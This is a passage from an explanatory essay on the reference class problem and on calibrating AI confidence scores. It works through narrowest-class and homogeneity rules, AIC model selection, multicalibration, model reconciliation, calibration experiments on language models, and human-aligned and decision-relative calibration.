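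which gives 52%. The actual figure is 47.5%, so the two factors together do slightly more harm than either rule predicts. Devanesan raises this difficulty with a patient who takes two drugs. If we know the effect of each drug but not how they interact, Devanesan argues, there is no rational way to arrive at a probability for that patient. That seems too strong for the thousand answers, where both rules come much closer to 47.5% than the overall 80% does, though nothing guarantees this elsewhere. Devanesan does accept that people can often form reasonably accurate beliefs about single cases.

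### Choosing the narrowest class

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. It works well on the thousand answers, where it selects the 200 medical questions from group B over the three wider classes and gives 47.5%.

If a developer has kept separate records by group and by topic, the rule no longer gives a single answer. Neither group B nor the class of medical questions contains the other, so neither counts as narrower under the rule. The same is true of scouts and Canadians.

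The rule also doesn't specify how reliable the statistics must be. With 200 answers, the 95% margin of error around 47.5% is about 7 percentage points. Dividing those answers equally among 20 languages leaves 10 per language and increases the margin to about 31 points. A developer who requires a margin of at most 5 points would have to use all 400 answers in group B, where the margin is just under 5, while one who accepts 10 points could use the 200. Both would be following Reichenbach's rule, but the first would show a user 0.65 and the second would show the same user 0.475.

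Dawid doubts that the frequency settles to a limit, called a "deep" risk, as more facts about a person are included. Nobody could gather much evidence for such a limit, because the class of people who match on every fact shrinks until only that person is left. Dawid also gives a reason to stop adding facts early. A forecaster assessing whether a prisoner is likely to be violent after release may be unable to get the probabilities right using every known detail, but can match the actual rates more easily using a few simple characteristics. The law could even specify which characteristics to use. The resulting score would be less tailored to the prisoner but easier to defend.

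### Choosing a class that no relevant fact divides

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a different stopping point in 1971. A class is homogeneous if no relevant fact divides it into parts with different frequencies, and Salmon's rule is to use the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. If the model is equally accurate on weekdays and at weekends, the developer has no reason to separate them, however much data is available. The rule also excludes using group B as a whole, because the model's accuracy there depends on the topic.

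The rule needs a limit on which facts the developer may use to sort answers. If the developer may sort them by whether they turned out to be right, only classes with all right or all wrong answers are homogeneous, and every probability is 0 or 1. The problem goes away if the rule bars divisions that use the outcome, as Dawid does when testing forecasts.

A class is homogeneous only if every permitted division leaves the frequency unchanged, and Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can find such a class, or even verify one, with finite data and computation. Samples also contain chance differences, so a developer who tests 20 irrelevant divisions at the usual 5% significance level should expect one of them to look relevant. A developer can therefore use homogeneity to show that a class is too broad, as with group B, but never to confirm that it is narrow enough.

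### Letting model selection choose

Courts meet the problem when they use statistics to value property or estimate the quantity of drugs a smuggler has carried. Opposing lawyers can each choose the comparison class that suits them. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, proposes to treat each choice of class as a statistical model and compare the models by a standard method. The main one Cheng discusses is the Akaike information criterion (AIC),

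AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data and L is the probability it gives to the outcomes that occurred. A lower AIC is better. Dividing a class always fits the data at least as well, but each extra frequency costs 2 points. Here is the result for the thousand answers.

| Basis of the score | Frequencies estimated | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| All answers together | 1 | 1,003 |
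| Topic | 2 | 940 |
| Group | 2 | 912 |
| Group and topic | 4 | 843 |

The division by group and topic has by far the lowest AIC. Unlike the Brier score on the same data, AIC also shows when to stop dividing. Dividing the four classes again by day of the week would add 24 frequencies and 48 points of penalty. If the day makes no difference, chance alone would improve the fit by about 24 points, so AIC would rise by about 24 and the developer would reject the division. AIC improves on the instruction to use reliable statistics because it gives opposing parties a common procedure.

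However, the procedure can only compare classes that somebody has proposed and recorded. If nobody stored the users' language, AIC cannot favor a division by language. The result also depends on the criterion. The Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, penalizes each extra frequency by ln N, or 6.9 points with 1,000 answers, so it rejects some divisions that AIC accepts.

The class that AIC selects also depends on the sample size. With about 40 answers in the same proportions, the penalty for dividing each group by topic would outweigh the better fit, and AIC would favor dividing by group alone. A medical question from group B would then score 0.65 instead of 0.475, even though the user, the question and the model were the same. Model selection finds the class that is likely to predict best from the available data. That is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't make the frequency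 in that class the user's true probability.

### Better and worse classes

None of these rules identifies a uniquely right class in every case, but that doesn't make all classes equally good. Suppose someone buys a ticket for each of group B's 200 medical questions. Each ticket pays $1 if the model's answer is right, and its price in dollars equals the model's score for that answer. The tickets pay out $95 in total.

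| Class used to set the price | Price of 200 tickets | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | $160 | $65 |
| Medical questions | $140 | $45 |
| Group B | $130 | $35 |
| Medical questions from group B | $95 | $0 |

A buyer who knows both the group and the topic would be foolish to pay 80 cents, even though 80% is a true frequency in a class that includes all these answers. Dawid reaches the same ranking without bets. All valid probabilities are relative to some body of information, but a person with more detailed information should use it instead of a cruder average.

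Dawid also describes a limit on how far reasonable forecasters can differ. If two forecasters use the same information, and each is calibrated on every subset that can be selected with it, the gap between their forecasts must shrink to zero as the number of cases grows. This holds only in the long run, so it doesn't fix the probability for any one person, and no method can guarantee calibration on every such subset. Still, the result leaves much less room for choice than the sceptical view suggests, because most of the remaining choice is about which facts to use.

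Roth and Tolbert argue that, for those who predict at scale, two models cannot disagree widely and remain equally well supported. Höltgen denies that the choice of class is a problem at all. Even if we accept the sceptic's view, a developer who has recorded both group and topic has no good reason to show 0.65 for a medical question from group B. If the developer has recorded only the group, 0.65 is the best number available. The developer can defend it as an improvement on 0.80 without presenting it as the chance that this particular answer is right.

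## The view that one score can satisfy many reference classes

One set of scores can be right on average in many reference classes at once. Suppose the developer scores group A's medical questions at 0.85 and its other questions at 0.95, and group B's medical questions at 0.475 and its other questions at 0.825. These scores are right on average for both groups, for both topics and for all thousand answers. A medical question from group B belongs both to the class of group B's questions and to the class of medical questions, and contrary to the sceptical view, the developer doesn't have to pick one. Computer scientists have a general method for finding scores that are right on average in many classes.

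### Calibration within every listed group

*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to protect against discrimination by algorithms. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) gives the example of systems that select high-risk patients for extra care. The systems' calibration differed by race, so applying one threshold to everybody could give some groups less access to care.

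The developer writes down a list of groups, which may overlap. A score is multicalibrated on the population D if, for every group g on the list and every value s that the system gives,

P_D(correct | score = s, case in g) = s.

This is the ordinary definition of calibration with one more condition, membership in group g. Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement. It requires only that each group's average score match its share of right answers, not that the scores be right at each level.

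Nobody can check exact equality with a finite sample, so working definitions allow some error. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) limits the average squared gap between score and accuracy in a group to α divided by the group's share of all cases. This makes the guarantee weakest for the smallest groups. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can be at most 5 percentage points in a group that makes up 40% of cases, but up to 32 points in a group that makes up 1%.

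### The algorithm

The developer needs the existing scores and a sample of answers marked right or wrong. For each combination of a listed group and a score level, the developer compares the score with the share of right answers. The developer picks the combination where a correction would help most, adjusts the scores there to close the gap, and checks all the combinations again, because correcting one group's scores can make them less accurate for an overlapping group. The process ends when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

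The corrections have to end because each one lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero. Closing a gap of d on a share μ of the cases lowers the Brier score by μd². If the developer ignores gaps smaller than 5 points and combinations with fewer than 5% of the cases, each correction lowers it by at least 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125, so a model that starts at 0.16 can undergo at most 1,280 corrections. The same argument shows that calibrating for more groups need not make the scores less accurate overall on the population the sample comes from.

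The table shows the thousand answers over three rounds. The developer first corrects the averages for groups A and B, then the averages for the two topics, and finally looks at each score level within each group.

| | Share right | Original score | After group averages | After topic averages | After score levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, medical | 85% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Group A, other | 95% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
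| Group B, medical | 47.5% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| Group B, other | 82.5% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| Brier score | | 0.160 | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.131 |

After the group corrections, medical questions have an average score of 0.80, but only 70% of the answers are right. The developer therefore subtracts 0.10 from every medical score and, by the same reasoning, adds 0.10 to the others. All four averages now match the outcomes, so the scores are multiaccurate, but they are still wrong for every row of the table. Of the 300 answers that now have a score of 1.00, 15 are wrong.

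Checking the score levels exposes these errors. Within group B, 200 answers have a score of 0.55 and only 95 of them are right, so the developer lowers the score to 0.475. The same check corrects the other three rows. Nobody had listed "medical questions from group B" as a group, but the developer could correct them separately because they were the only questions in group B with a score of 0.55. A developer who tolerated gaps of up to 10 points would have stopped a round earlier and left their score at 0.55.

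A score can still be far off for groups defined by a feature that nobody has listed. Suppose 100 of group B's 200 medical questions are in English and 100 are in another language, and the model gets 70 of the English questions right but only 25 of the others. The score of 0.475 is then 22.5 points too low for the English questions and 22.5 points too high for the rest. These errors cancel in every group and at every score level the developer has checked, so more data on the same groups would not reveal them, but adding language to the list of features would.

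Overlapping groups make better use of data than separate ones. Correcting the 50 combinations of ten languages and five topics separately took 350 marked answers each, or 17,500 in total. If the developer instead lists the languages and topics as 15 overlapping groups, 3,500 answers are enough to correct the averages, because each answer counts towards both a language and a topic. Checking score levels within the groups takes more answers. According to Roth and Tolbert, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the rarest group gets rarer. Adding groups therefore requires little extra data unless some of them are small.

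### One person and many people

The philosophical puzzle usually concerns a single forecast, such as whether Alice will die within the next 12 months. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* calls this the individual reference class problem and separates it from the problem that arises when a model scores thousands of people. Two models might both match the outcomes in every class anyone has checked but give many people very different scores. A hospital that sends nurses to the patients most likely to be readmitted would then send them to different patients depending on which model it had bought, and it would have no evidence to favor either model.

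Roth and Tolbert argue that the arbitrariness of single forecasts does not make models arbitrary. They reason that two models that disagree about many people predict different rates of the outcome among those people, and the hospital can check those rates by counting. With the sceptic's two scores for group B, a model that gives everyone 0.80 predicts 320 right answers out of 400 in that group, and a model that gives the group 0.65 predicts 260. The count is 260, which rules out the first model as an account of group B but doesn't establish the right score for any single answer.

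### Reconciling two models

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives a procedure for reconciling two models that disagree. Two parties choose a tolerance ε and collect all the cases on which their models differ by more than ε. They split these cases into two parts according to which model gives the higher score. In each part, the models' average scores differ by more than ε, but there is only one actual rate, so at least one model must miss it by more than ε/2. If the models disagree often, at least one part is large enough to measure that rate from a modest sample. The parties shift the scores of the model that misses the rate, which lowers its Brier score, and then compare the two models again.

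In this example, the group-based and topic-based scores are both perfectly calibrated on the thousand answers, and ε is 0.10.

| | Share right | Scores by group, before and after | Scores by topic, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, medical | 85% | 0.90, unchanged | 0.70, then 0.85 |
| Group A, other | 95% | 0.90, unchanged | 0.90, unchanged |
| Group B, medical | 47.5% | 0.65, unchanged | 0.70, unchanged |
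| Group B, other | 82.5% | 0.65, then 0.825 | 0.90, unchanged |

The models start 20 points apart on group A's medical questions, where the topic model makes the larger error, and 25 points apart on group B's other questions, where the group model does. Two corrections bring them within 7.5 points of each other everywhere and lower both models' Brier scores. But on group B's medical questions, both models gave scores of 0.65 to 0.70 from the start, and only 47.5% of those answers are right. Roth and colleagues say the procedure guarantees agreement but not accuracy. Every correction reduces error, but the corrections stop once the models agree, even if both are wrong. A tolerance below 5 points would have included these questions in the comparison.

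By the theorem, the final models differ by more than ε on at most a share ε of the population, and neither has a higher Brier score than it started with. The amount of data required does not depend on the models' complexity or how many facts they use about each person. Roth and Tolbert calculate that, ignoring constant factors, models with starting Brier scores of 0.1 or less need about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases.

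This does not resolve the problem Hájek raised about the single person. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. Because there are few such people, they suggest that an institution refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever score is more favorable to them. Even where the models agree, the outcomes may fit more than one account of the individual case. If it rains on half of all days with no discernible pattern, weather records cannot show whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time.

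The argument also requires both parties to accept the same sample, or at least the same way of drawing one. Two developers whose models serve different users may each be right about their own users, and if they pooled their outcomes, they would still have to decide how to weight them.

### Tests on language models

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They used four models that are small by today's standards and six sets of questions. The starting score was the probability each model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. Benchmark questions don't come with ready-made groups, so the researchers created them, either by clustering questions with similar wording and content or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involved mathematics.

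With the clustered groups, every form of recalibration helped, but the groups added little. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the average Brier score fell from 0.305 to 0.228 when the researchers shifted and stretched all the scores together, and to 0.225 with their best version of multicalibration. Across the six datasets, using groups never improved the Brier score by more than 2% over the better of two methods that ignored them. The basic multicalibration algorithm did worse than both of those methods on all six, because it kept correcting small sets of answers whose calibration gaps were partly due to chance. The researchers improved it by correcting wider ranges of scores at a time and stopping when the Brier score on separate data no longer fell.

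Fedorova and colleagues found larger gains with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. They used another language model to record, for example, whether each chain expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. They then defined groups by these features as well as by topic. The table gives Brier scores on questions they held back from the recalibration. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and TriviaQA and PopQA consist of short factual questions.

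| Groups used for recalibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%. The full list lowered it by 18% to 26% compared with treating all answers as one group.

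MMLU answers on computer security show where the gain comes from. After recalibration by topic, scores between 70% and 80% looked accurate, with an average of 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers right. But when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The errors in the two groups had cancelled out, as in the invented example of English and non-English questions.

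Recalibrating by reasoning group, without using the topics, also made the scores better calibrated within topics than one-group recalibration did on all four benchmarks. The errors seem to have depended partly on how the model reasoned, whatever the subject. If that were also true across groups of users, a developer could correct much of group B's miscalibration without knowing who was in it. Neither experiment tested this, because the researchers grouped questions and answers rather than users.

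### Whether ordinary recalibration is enough

Every correction in the algorithm lowers the Brier score, so a model that already had the lowest Brier score achievable with the listed features would have nothing left to correct. Developers already train and recalibrate models to reduce error, so they might get most of the benefit of multicalibration without trying. The 2024 results support this. Detommaso and colleagues also measured calibration within 16 MMLU subjects, this time with groups based on the yes-or-no questions. On law, correcting the scores with these groups reduced the typical gap between score and accuracy from about 36 points to 9. Shifting and stretching all the scores together, without groups, reduced it to 10.

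The results for Qwen3-8B are the opposite, probably because the groups differ. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, for algorithms of this kind, adding groups can lower the final Brier score only if the new groups reveal errors that the existing ones miss. Clusters of similar questions may have added little information beyond the starting scores, whereas the reasoning contained new information about which answers were wrong. Even informative groups do not guarantee an improvement, because the order of corrections can matter.

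A developer can decide case by case whether multicalibration is useful. If group B's scores are already calibrated at every level on new data, it won't help those users. Otherwise, the developer should keep a correction only if it also lowers the Brier score on data not used to estimate it.

### Who lists the groups

Multicalibration requires choosing a list of reference classes instead of one, and a sceptic can ask what justifies the list. Hu's argument about perfect predictors implies that including every possible group would make the scores perfect, but that would require repeated observations of every possible case, so any practical list leaves some groups out.

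Still, choosing a list of classes is easier to defend than choosing one class. A developer can add language without dropping age or topic, so people who disagree about which class matters can often have all of their classes included, if there is enough data. Fedorova and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for including a group. Accurate scores may matter for that group in their own right, as with medical questions, or the group may only help to predict errors, as with answers whose reasoning expresses doubt. Developers can test whether a group helps to predict errors, but somebody has to decide which groups are owed accurate scores.

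Developers can also look for errors without naming the groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to a language model that judges which of two responses is better, using a numerical representation of each comparison instead of a list of groups. The paper proves a limit on the remaining bias for any group whose pattern of errors can be recovered from that representation, and shows that also naming known groups can reduce their error further. A representation of a question's text would probably reflect its language, so this approach might catch the error in group B's medical scores. It could not catch an error linked to the user's age if nothing in the text indicated age.

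People outside the company can add groups later. Roth and colleagues mention a proposal for "bias bounties", in which anyone who finds a group on which a model does badly can use that finding to correct it. Each valid finding improves the scores, so the first list of groups doesn't have to be complete.

A complete list would not help if the recorded outcomes were wrong. An early version of the original paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), distinguishes biases already present in the data from biases that the analysis adds, and addresses only the latter. If the people marking group B's answers read the language poorly and accept wrong answers, multicalibration will raise the scores to match their mistakes.

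### When the users change

All of these guarantees apply only to the population the sample came from. Detommaso and colleagues limit theirs to prompts distributed like those used for calibration, and they exclude prompts written to defeat the system. Fedorova and colleagues warn that scores corrected on trivia may fail on politics. In their tests, each set of corrections did worse on the other benchmarks than on its own benchmark, although corrections based on reasoning transferred well. Reconciliation has the same limit. Roth and colleagues note that the 1% of the sample on whom two models disagree could represent many more people if the sample does not reflect the population.

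However, multicalibration can protect against some kinds of dataset shift before they occur. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) studied how to estimate the average outcome in a target population from outcomes in a source population. The usual method, propensity score reweighting, gives more weight to people who are more common in the target, and must be repeated for each new target. Kim and colleagues proved that a single set of scores, corrected using only the source data, can do almost as well for many targets.

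The reason takes one line. Let p(X) be the score for a case with features X, let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not, and let w(X) be how many times more common such a case is in the target than in the source. If the relation between X and Y is the same in both populations,

average over source of w(X) × (Y − p(X)) = average over target of (Y − p(X)).

The right-hand side is the error of the average score in the target. The left-hand side uses only the source. The developer can bring it close to zero before the target exists by including w among the functions to check. These functions generalize the list of groups because they can give each case any weight instead of only including or excluding it.

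When group B grows from 40% to 80% of the thousand answers, w is 1/3 for group A and 2 for group B, so any score that is right on average in both groups is still right on average after the change. The multiaccurate scores from the second round of the table now average 0.70, matching the new accuracy, while the original score stays at 0.80. But multiaccuracy only guarantees that scores are right on average. The score of 0.55 for group B's medical questions is still 7.5 points too high, and it now applies to twice the share of answers. The fully multicalibrated scores remain right at every level.

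Kim and colleagues tested the weaker, multiaccurate form on two US health surveys. In the source survey, 27.7% of adults died within 15 years, compared with 17.6% in the target survey, which had a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. A standard machine-learning model trained on the source survey misestimated the target survey's death rate by 1.1 percentage points, and correcting the model reduced the error to 0.5. The correction also brought the estimates closer to the true rates in 11 of 12 demographic groups. For people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.2%, the error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8. In the remaining group, people aged 75 and over, the error rose from 0.5 points to 2.2.

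A second test showed that the protection covers only shifts that the developer's chosen functions can at least approximately describe. The researchers used surveys about voting in the 2014 US midterm election to create increasingly extreme differences between source and target. Some followed a smooth formula, and others followed a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no splits. Scores corrected with decision trees stayed accurate when the shift followed a tree but had considerable errors when it followed the smooth formula.

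It also requires the relation between features and outcomes to stay the same, and whether it does depends on which features the developer recorded. Suppose the English share of group B's medical questions falls from half to a fifth, and nobody has recorded language. Accuracy on these questions drops from 47.5% to 34%, so the score of 0.475 is now 13.5 points too high. If language had been on the list, the developer would already have separate scores of 0.70 for English and 0.25 for other languages, and both would still be right. However, a new guideline that changes the correct drug dose can make the old answers wrong in every group on the list, and the developer will find out only by marking new answers.

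## The view that the use of the score decides the population

With multicalibration, a developer still has to choose the groups. Höltgen argues that this choice should depend on what people will do with the score. On this view, the score has to be calibrated on the sets of cases that matter to their decisions, and the developer can ignore other sets.

### Probabilities as outputs of a method

Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone reduces a situation to a few recorded facts, and a mathematical function turns them into a number. For a rain forecast, the facts are measurements such as temperature and air pressure, and the function is a computer model. Angelina Jolie's doctors presumably described her as a woman with a certain mutation and looked up a frequency.

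Even casino odds fit this account. Players calculate them by assuming that the wheel is symmetrical and ignoring the croupier and the table. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than those odds do, so the same spin had one probability for them and another for everyone else. Höltgen holds that neither probability is a property of the spin itself, because no event has a true probability of its own that a method could discover.

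Höltgen thinks Hájek's proposal that all probability is conditional on a class doesn't go far enough, because choosing a class doesn't settle the probability. Two actuaries can both class John Smith as a consumptive Englishman of 50 and still give him different chances of reaching 61, because they use different mortality tables.

Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is not a problem. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so people can choose a method that should be calibrated on the sets they care about. They no longer have to ask which class gives the true probability, and they decide which class to act on by choosing a method.

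### What calibration lets a user foresee

Höltgen supports this with a result about utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Let p be the score for an answer, let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let u(1) and u(0) be the utilities of those two outcomes. Then

Σ [y·u(1) + (1 − y)·u(0)] = Σ [p·u(1) + (1 − p)·u(0)],

provided the scores are calibrated on every set of cases that share the same u(1) and on every set that share the same u(0). The left side is the total utility the person will receive. The right side uses only the scores, so the person can calculate it in advance.

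The proof groups the cases by the size of their payoff. The total payoff is the sum of each size multiplied by the number of times the person receives it. If the scores are calibrated on the cases with a given payoff, they add up to that number, so the person can replace the count with the sum of the scores. It doesn't matter which of those cases turn out well, because they all have the same payoff.

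Suppose the users in group B rely on all 400 of their answers, and each right answer is worth 1 point to them.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Total foreseen from 0.65 | Total foreseen from group and topic | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point on every question | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 points on medical questions, 1 on others | −510 | −825 | −825 |

If all mistakes are equally harmful, group B is a good enough population, and splitting it by topic doesn't improve the forecast of the total loss. But if medical mistakes are ten times as harmful as others, a forecast based on the score of 0.65 leaves out more than a third of the loss.

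Ordinary calibration, at each score level, is enough for a common kind of decision. Höltgen imagines someone who loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 points by getting wet without one. If the chance of rain is p, the person loses 1 − p points on average by carrying the umbrella and 3p by leaving it at home, so they should carry it when p is above 25%. If these losses are the same every day, a forecast calibrated at each level lets the person compare this threshold with any other and pick the one that suits them. If wind makes umbrellas less useful, the forecast also has to be calibrated on windy days. To compare every possible sequence of decisions, the person would need a perfect forecast.

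Others give calibration a smaller role. Perdomo and Recht argue in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) that it is useful for communication, because it gives "70%" a meaning that forecaster and listener share. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) describes the benefit to a business in which one team makes forecasts, another makes decisions, and neither needs to know the details of the other's work. Höltgen replies that calibrated scores also lead to better decisions than miscalibrated scores that discriminate equally well.

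### When the user knows something the model doesn't

So far the user has acted on the score alone. A doctor who has examined a patient has an opinion before seeing the model's score, and may know things missing from the patient's record. For this doctor, the relevant cases are those in which the model's score is s and the doctor's prior opinion is h. A score can be calibrated over all patients and still be badly wrong in these cases.

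Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call users rational if they become more willing to act as either the score or their own confidence rises. They prove that with some perfectly calibrated scores, no rational user can make the best decisions. The table follows their smallest construction, with invented frequencies of 20% and 80%. Each filled cell stands for 100 patients and gives the share who have the disease.

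| | Doctor's confidence low | Doctor's confidence medium | Doctor's confidence high | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 | | | 80% | 80% |
| Score 0.5 | | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Score 0.4 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 40% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's confidence is informative too, since the disease becomes more common as that confidence rises. A doctor who uses only the score, or only their own judgment, gets 60% of the diagnoses right. Using both rationally raises this to 70% at best, but someone who knew the whole table would get 80%. The difference comes from the middle row, where the doctor should diagnose the disease when moderately confident of it and rule it out when highly confident, which no rational doctor would do.

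A score is human-aligned if the outcome never becomes less likely when the score and the user's confidence both rise or stay the same. Human-aligned calibration requires the score to be calibrated as well. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that multicalibration achieves both if the groups are the levels of the user's confidence. In the example, the score of 0.5 would become 0.8 for moderately confident doctors and 0.2 for highly confident ones. If the other rows were corrected in the same way, doctors could get 80% right by following the score. But the system would need the doctor's opinion first, and it would give two doctors different scores for the same patient if their opinions differed.

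### Experiments on alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for this effect in 15,063 predictions that other researchers had collected from 471 people. The participants dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised US cities or guessed incomes from census data, and gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's. They generally moved towards the AI's score, whatever their initial confidence. People with the AI achieved a higher AUROC than the AI alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best.

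That fits the theory, but the other tasks fit it less well. Alignment was worst on the census task, yet people using the AI did almost as well there as the AI alone, with an AUROC of 0.799 against 0.800. Alignment was much better on the paintings, but people fell further behind the AI there, with 0.820 against 0.867. The tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of alignment, and the researchers advise caution.

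*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025) varied alignment within a single task. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Each person played 24 rounds, with about 100 people in each of four groups. The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design, because for every score half the piles were redder than the score implied and half were less red. For the least aligned group, the researchers chose which cards to show so that the redder piles tended to look less red and the less red piles tended to look redder. Of two better-aligned groups, one saw a random sample and the other saw cards that exaggerated the difference between the piles.

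When participants first guessed the less likely color, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the right color at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. When participants first guessed the likelier color, the better-aligned groups did 1 or 2 points worse. The benefit did not come from better calibration, since the least aligned group had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's 2025 preprint of the study gives an ECE of 0.036 for that group, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 for the other two.

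This comparison changed what people knew, but a developer can usually change only the score. The fourth group is a better test of changing the score. It saw cards chosen in the same misleading way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI separately for four levels of participants' own confidence, using games played by other people. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but final guesses improved by only about 2 points, and the evidence for that gain was weak in rounds where the first guess had been wrong.

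Alignment may help more over time. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) studied how quickly someone can learn when to trust a score. With four levels of personal confidence and 13 possible scores, as in the card game, a user without alignment has 52 combinations to learn about. If the score is aligned, the user needs to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of confidence. On data from both earlier studies, learning algorithms that looked for thresholds made fewer serious mistakes than one that treated every combination separately, except on the census task. This result shows that alignment makes the problem easier, but because the learners were algorithms, it doesn't show that people would learn faster.

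### Users with different stakes

Differences in stakes alone don't usually require different scores. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider someone who can either accept a model's answer or say "I don't know". A wrong answer carries a loss of 1, and abstaining carries a smaller loss, β. They prove that an ordinary calibrated confidence score works for any β. Each person accepts answers that score above 1 − β, so only the threshold depends on the stakes.

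Stakes do affect how much a user gains from recalibration. The next table shows the total cost of group B's 400 questions under three sets of scores, assuming its users can check an answer elsewhere instead of abstaining.

| Cost of checking an answer | Accept answers scoring above | Original score, 0.80 | Group score, 0.65 | Score by group and topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
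| 0.3 | 0.70 | 140 | 120 | 95 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

Recalibrating to group B helps only the users in the middle row, and they would gain more from a score that also depended on topic. Users in the other rows would make the same decisions with any of these scores. This supports Höltgen's view that the use of a score determines which population matters, but it also shows that one detailed score can serve all three kinds of user.

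A calibrated confidence score can leave out information that a decision depends on. A model might assign 80% confidence to the diagnosis that a skin lesion is a harmless mole. A patient deciding on surgery also needs to know whether the other 20% is mostly melanoma or mostly some other harmless condition. A single confidence score doesn't show this. Zhao and colleagues therefore recalibrate the probabilities of all the diagnoses for a stated range of decisions. Users can then check whether their decision falls within that range.

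A provider that doesn't know its users' stakes can also try omniprediction. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes this as using a single predictor that lets each user do about as well as they could with any decision rule from a chosen set. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* that omniprediction is strictly easier than multicalibration, so it can take less data. A provider that cares only about its users' decisions may therefore not need a score calibrated in every listed group.

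Providers also have a stake in the score. Suppose the provider refunds $1 for each wrong answer. With a score of 0.80 on all thousand answers, it can predict its 200 refunds exactly, but the users in group B would expect 80 wrong answers out of 400 and get 140. On Höltgen's account, each side knows which set it wants the score to be calibrated on, but the account gives no way to decide whose set should come first. A score by group and topic would satisfy both, if the provider had the data and was willing to use it.

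### A decision made only once

Calibration describes frequencies across many cases, but a patient may face only one decision about breast surgery. Höltgen accepts that nobody can count on calibration over a handful of grave decisions, but replies that we should judge the policy behind a decision rather than the single act. A method's past calibration, if good, gives a patient some reason, even if a weak one, to expect an outcome with a high score.

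A bound that Höltgen uses shows how weakly a population's average error constrains the error on a single case. Among all possible samples of n cases from a population, the share whose average error exceeds the population's by more than ε is below exp(−nε²/2). For 500 cases and an ε of 0.15, that is less than 0.4%. For a single case, even an ε of 0.5 gives a limit of about 88%, which rules out very little.

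Höltgen therefore suggests that people may reasonably be more cautious about a single grave decision than about many small ones, and models this by replacing the score with a range. For group B's medical questions, the margin of error turns 47.5% into a range of roughly 41% to 54%. Someone willing to rely on any answer above 45% would accept one that scores 47.5%, but would check it if they went by the bottom of the range. A doctor who advises hundreds of patients can reasonably go by the average, while the patient has good reason to want a margin of safety. Höltgen's suggestion gives the patient a sensible way to act, but the score still doesn't guarantee anything about their case.

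### Accuracy or usefulness

In Höltgen's view, the choice of population depends on usefulness, but accuracy on the chosen population is still measured by counting correct answers. A score of 0.80 is too high for group B however the scores are used, although the error doesn't matter to users who check every answer anyway.

This view also leaves part of the reference class problem unsolved. Höltgen assumes that a method calibrated on past cases will stay calibrated on similar future cases, and grants that judging similarity takes experience. A developer who wants calibrated scores for next month's medical questions has to decide which past questions resemble them. That is a choice of reference class, and knowing what the users have at stake isn't enough to make it.

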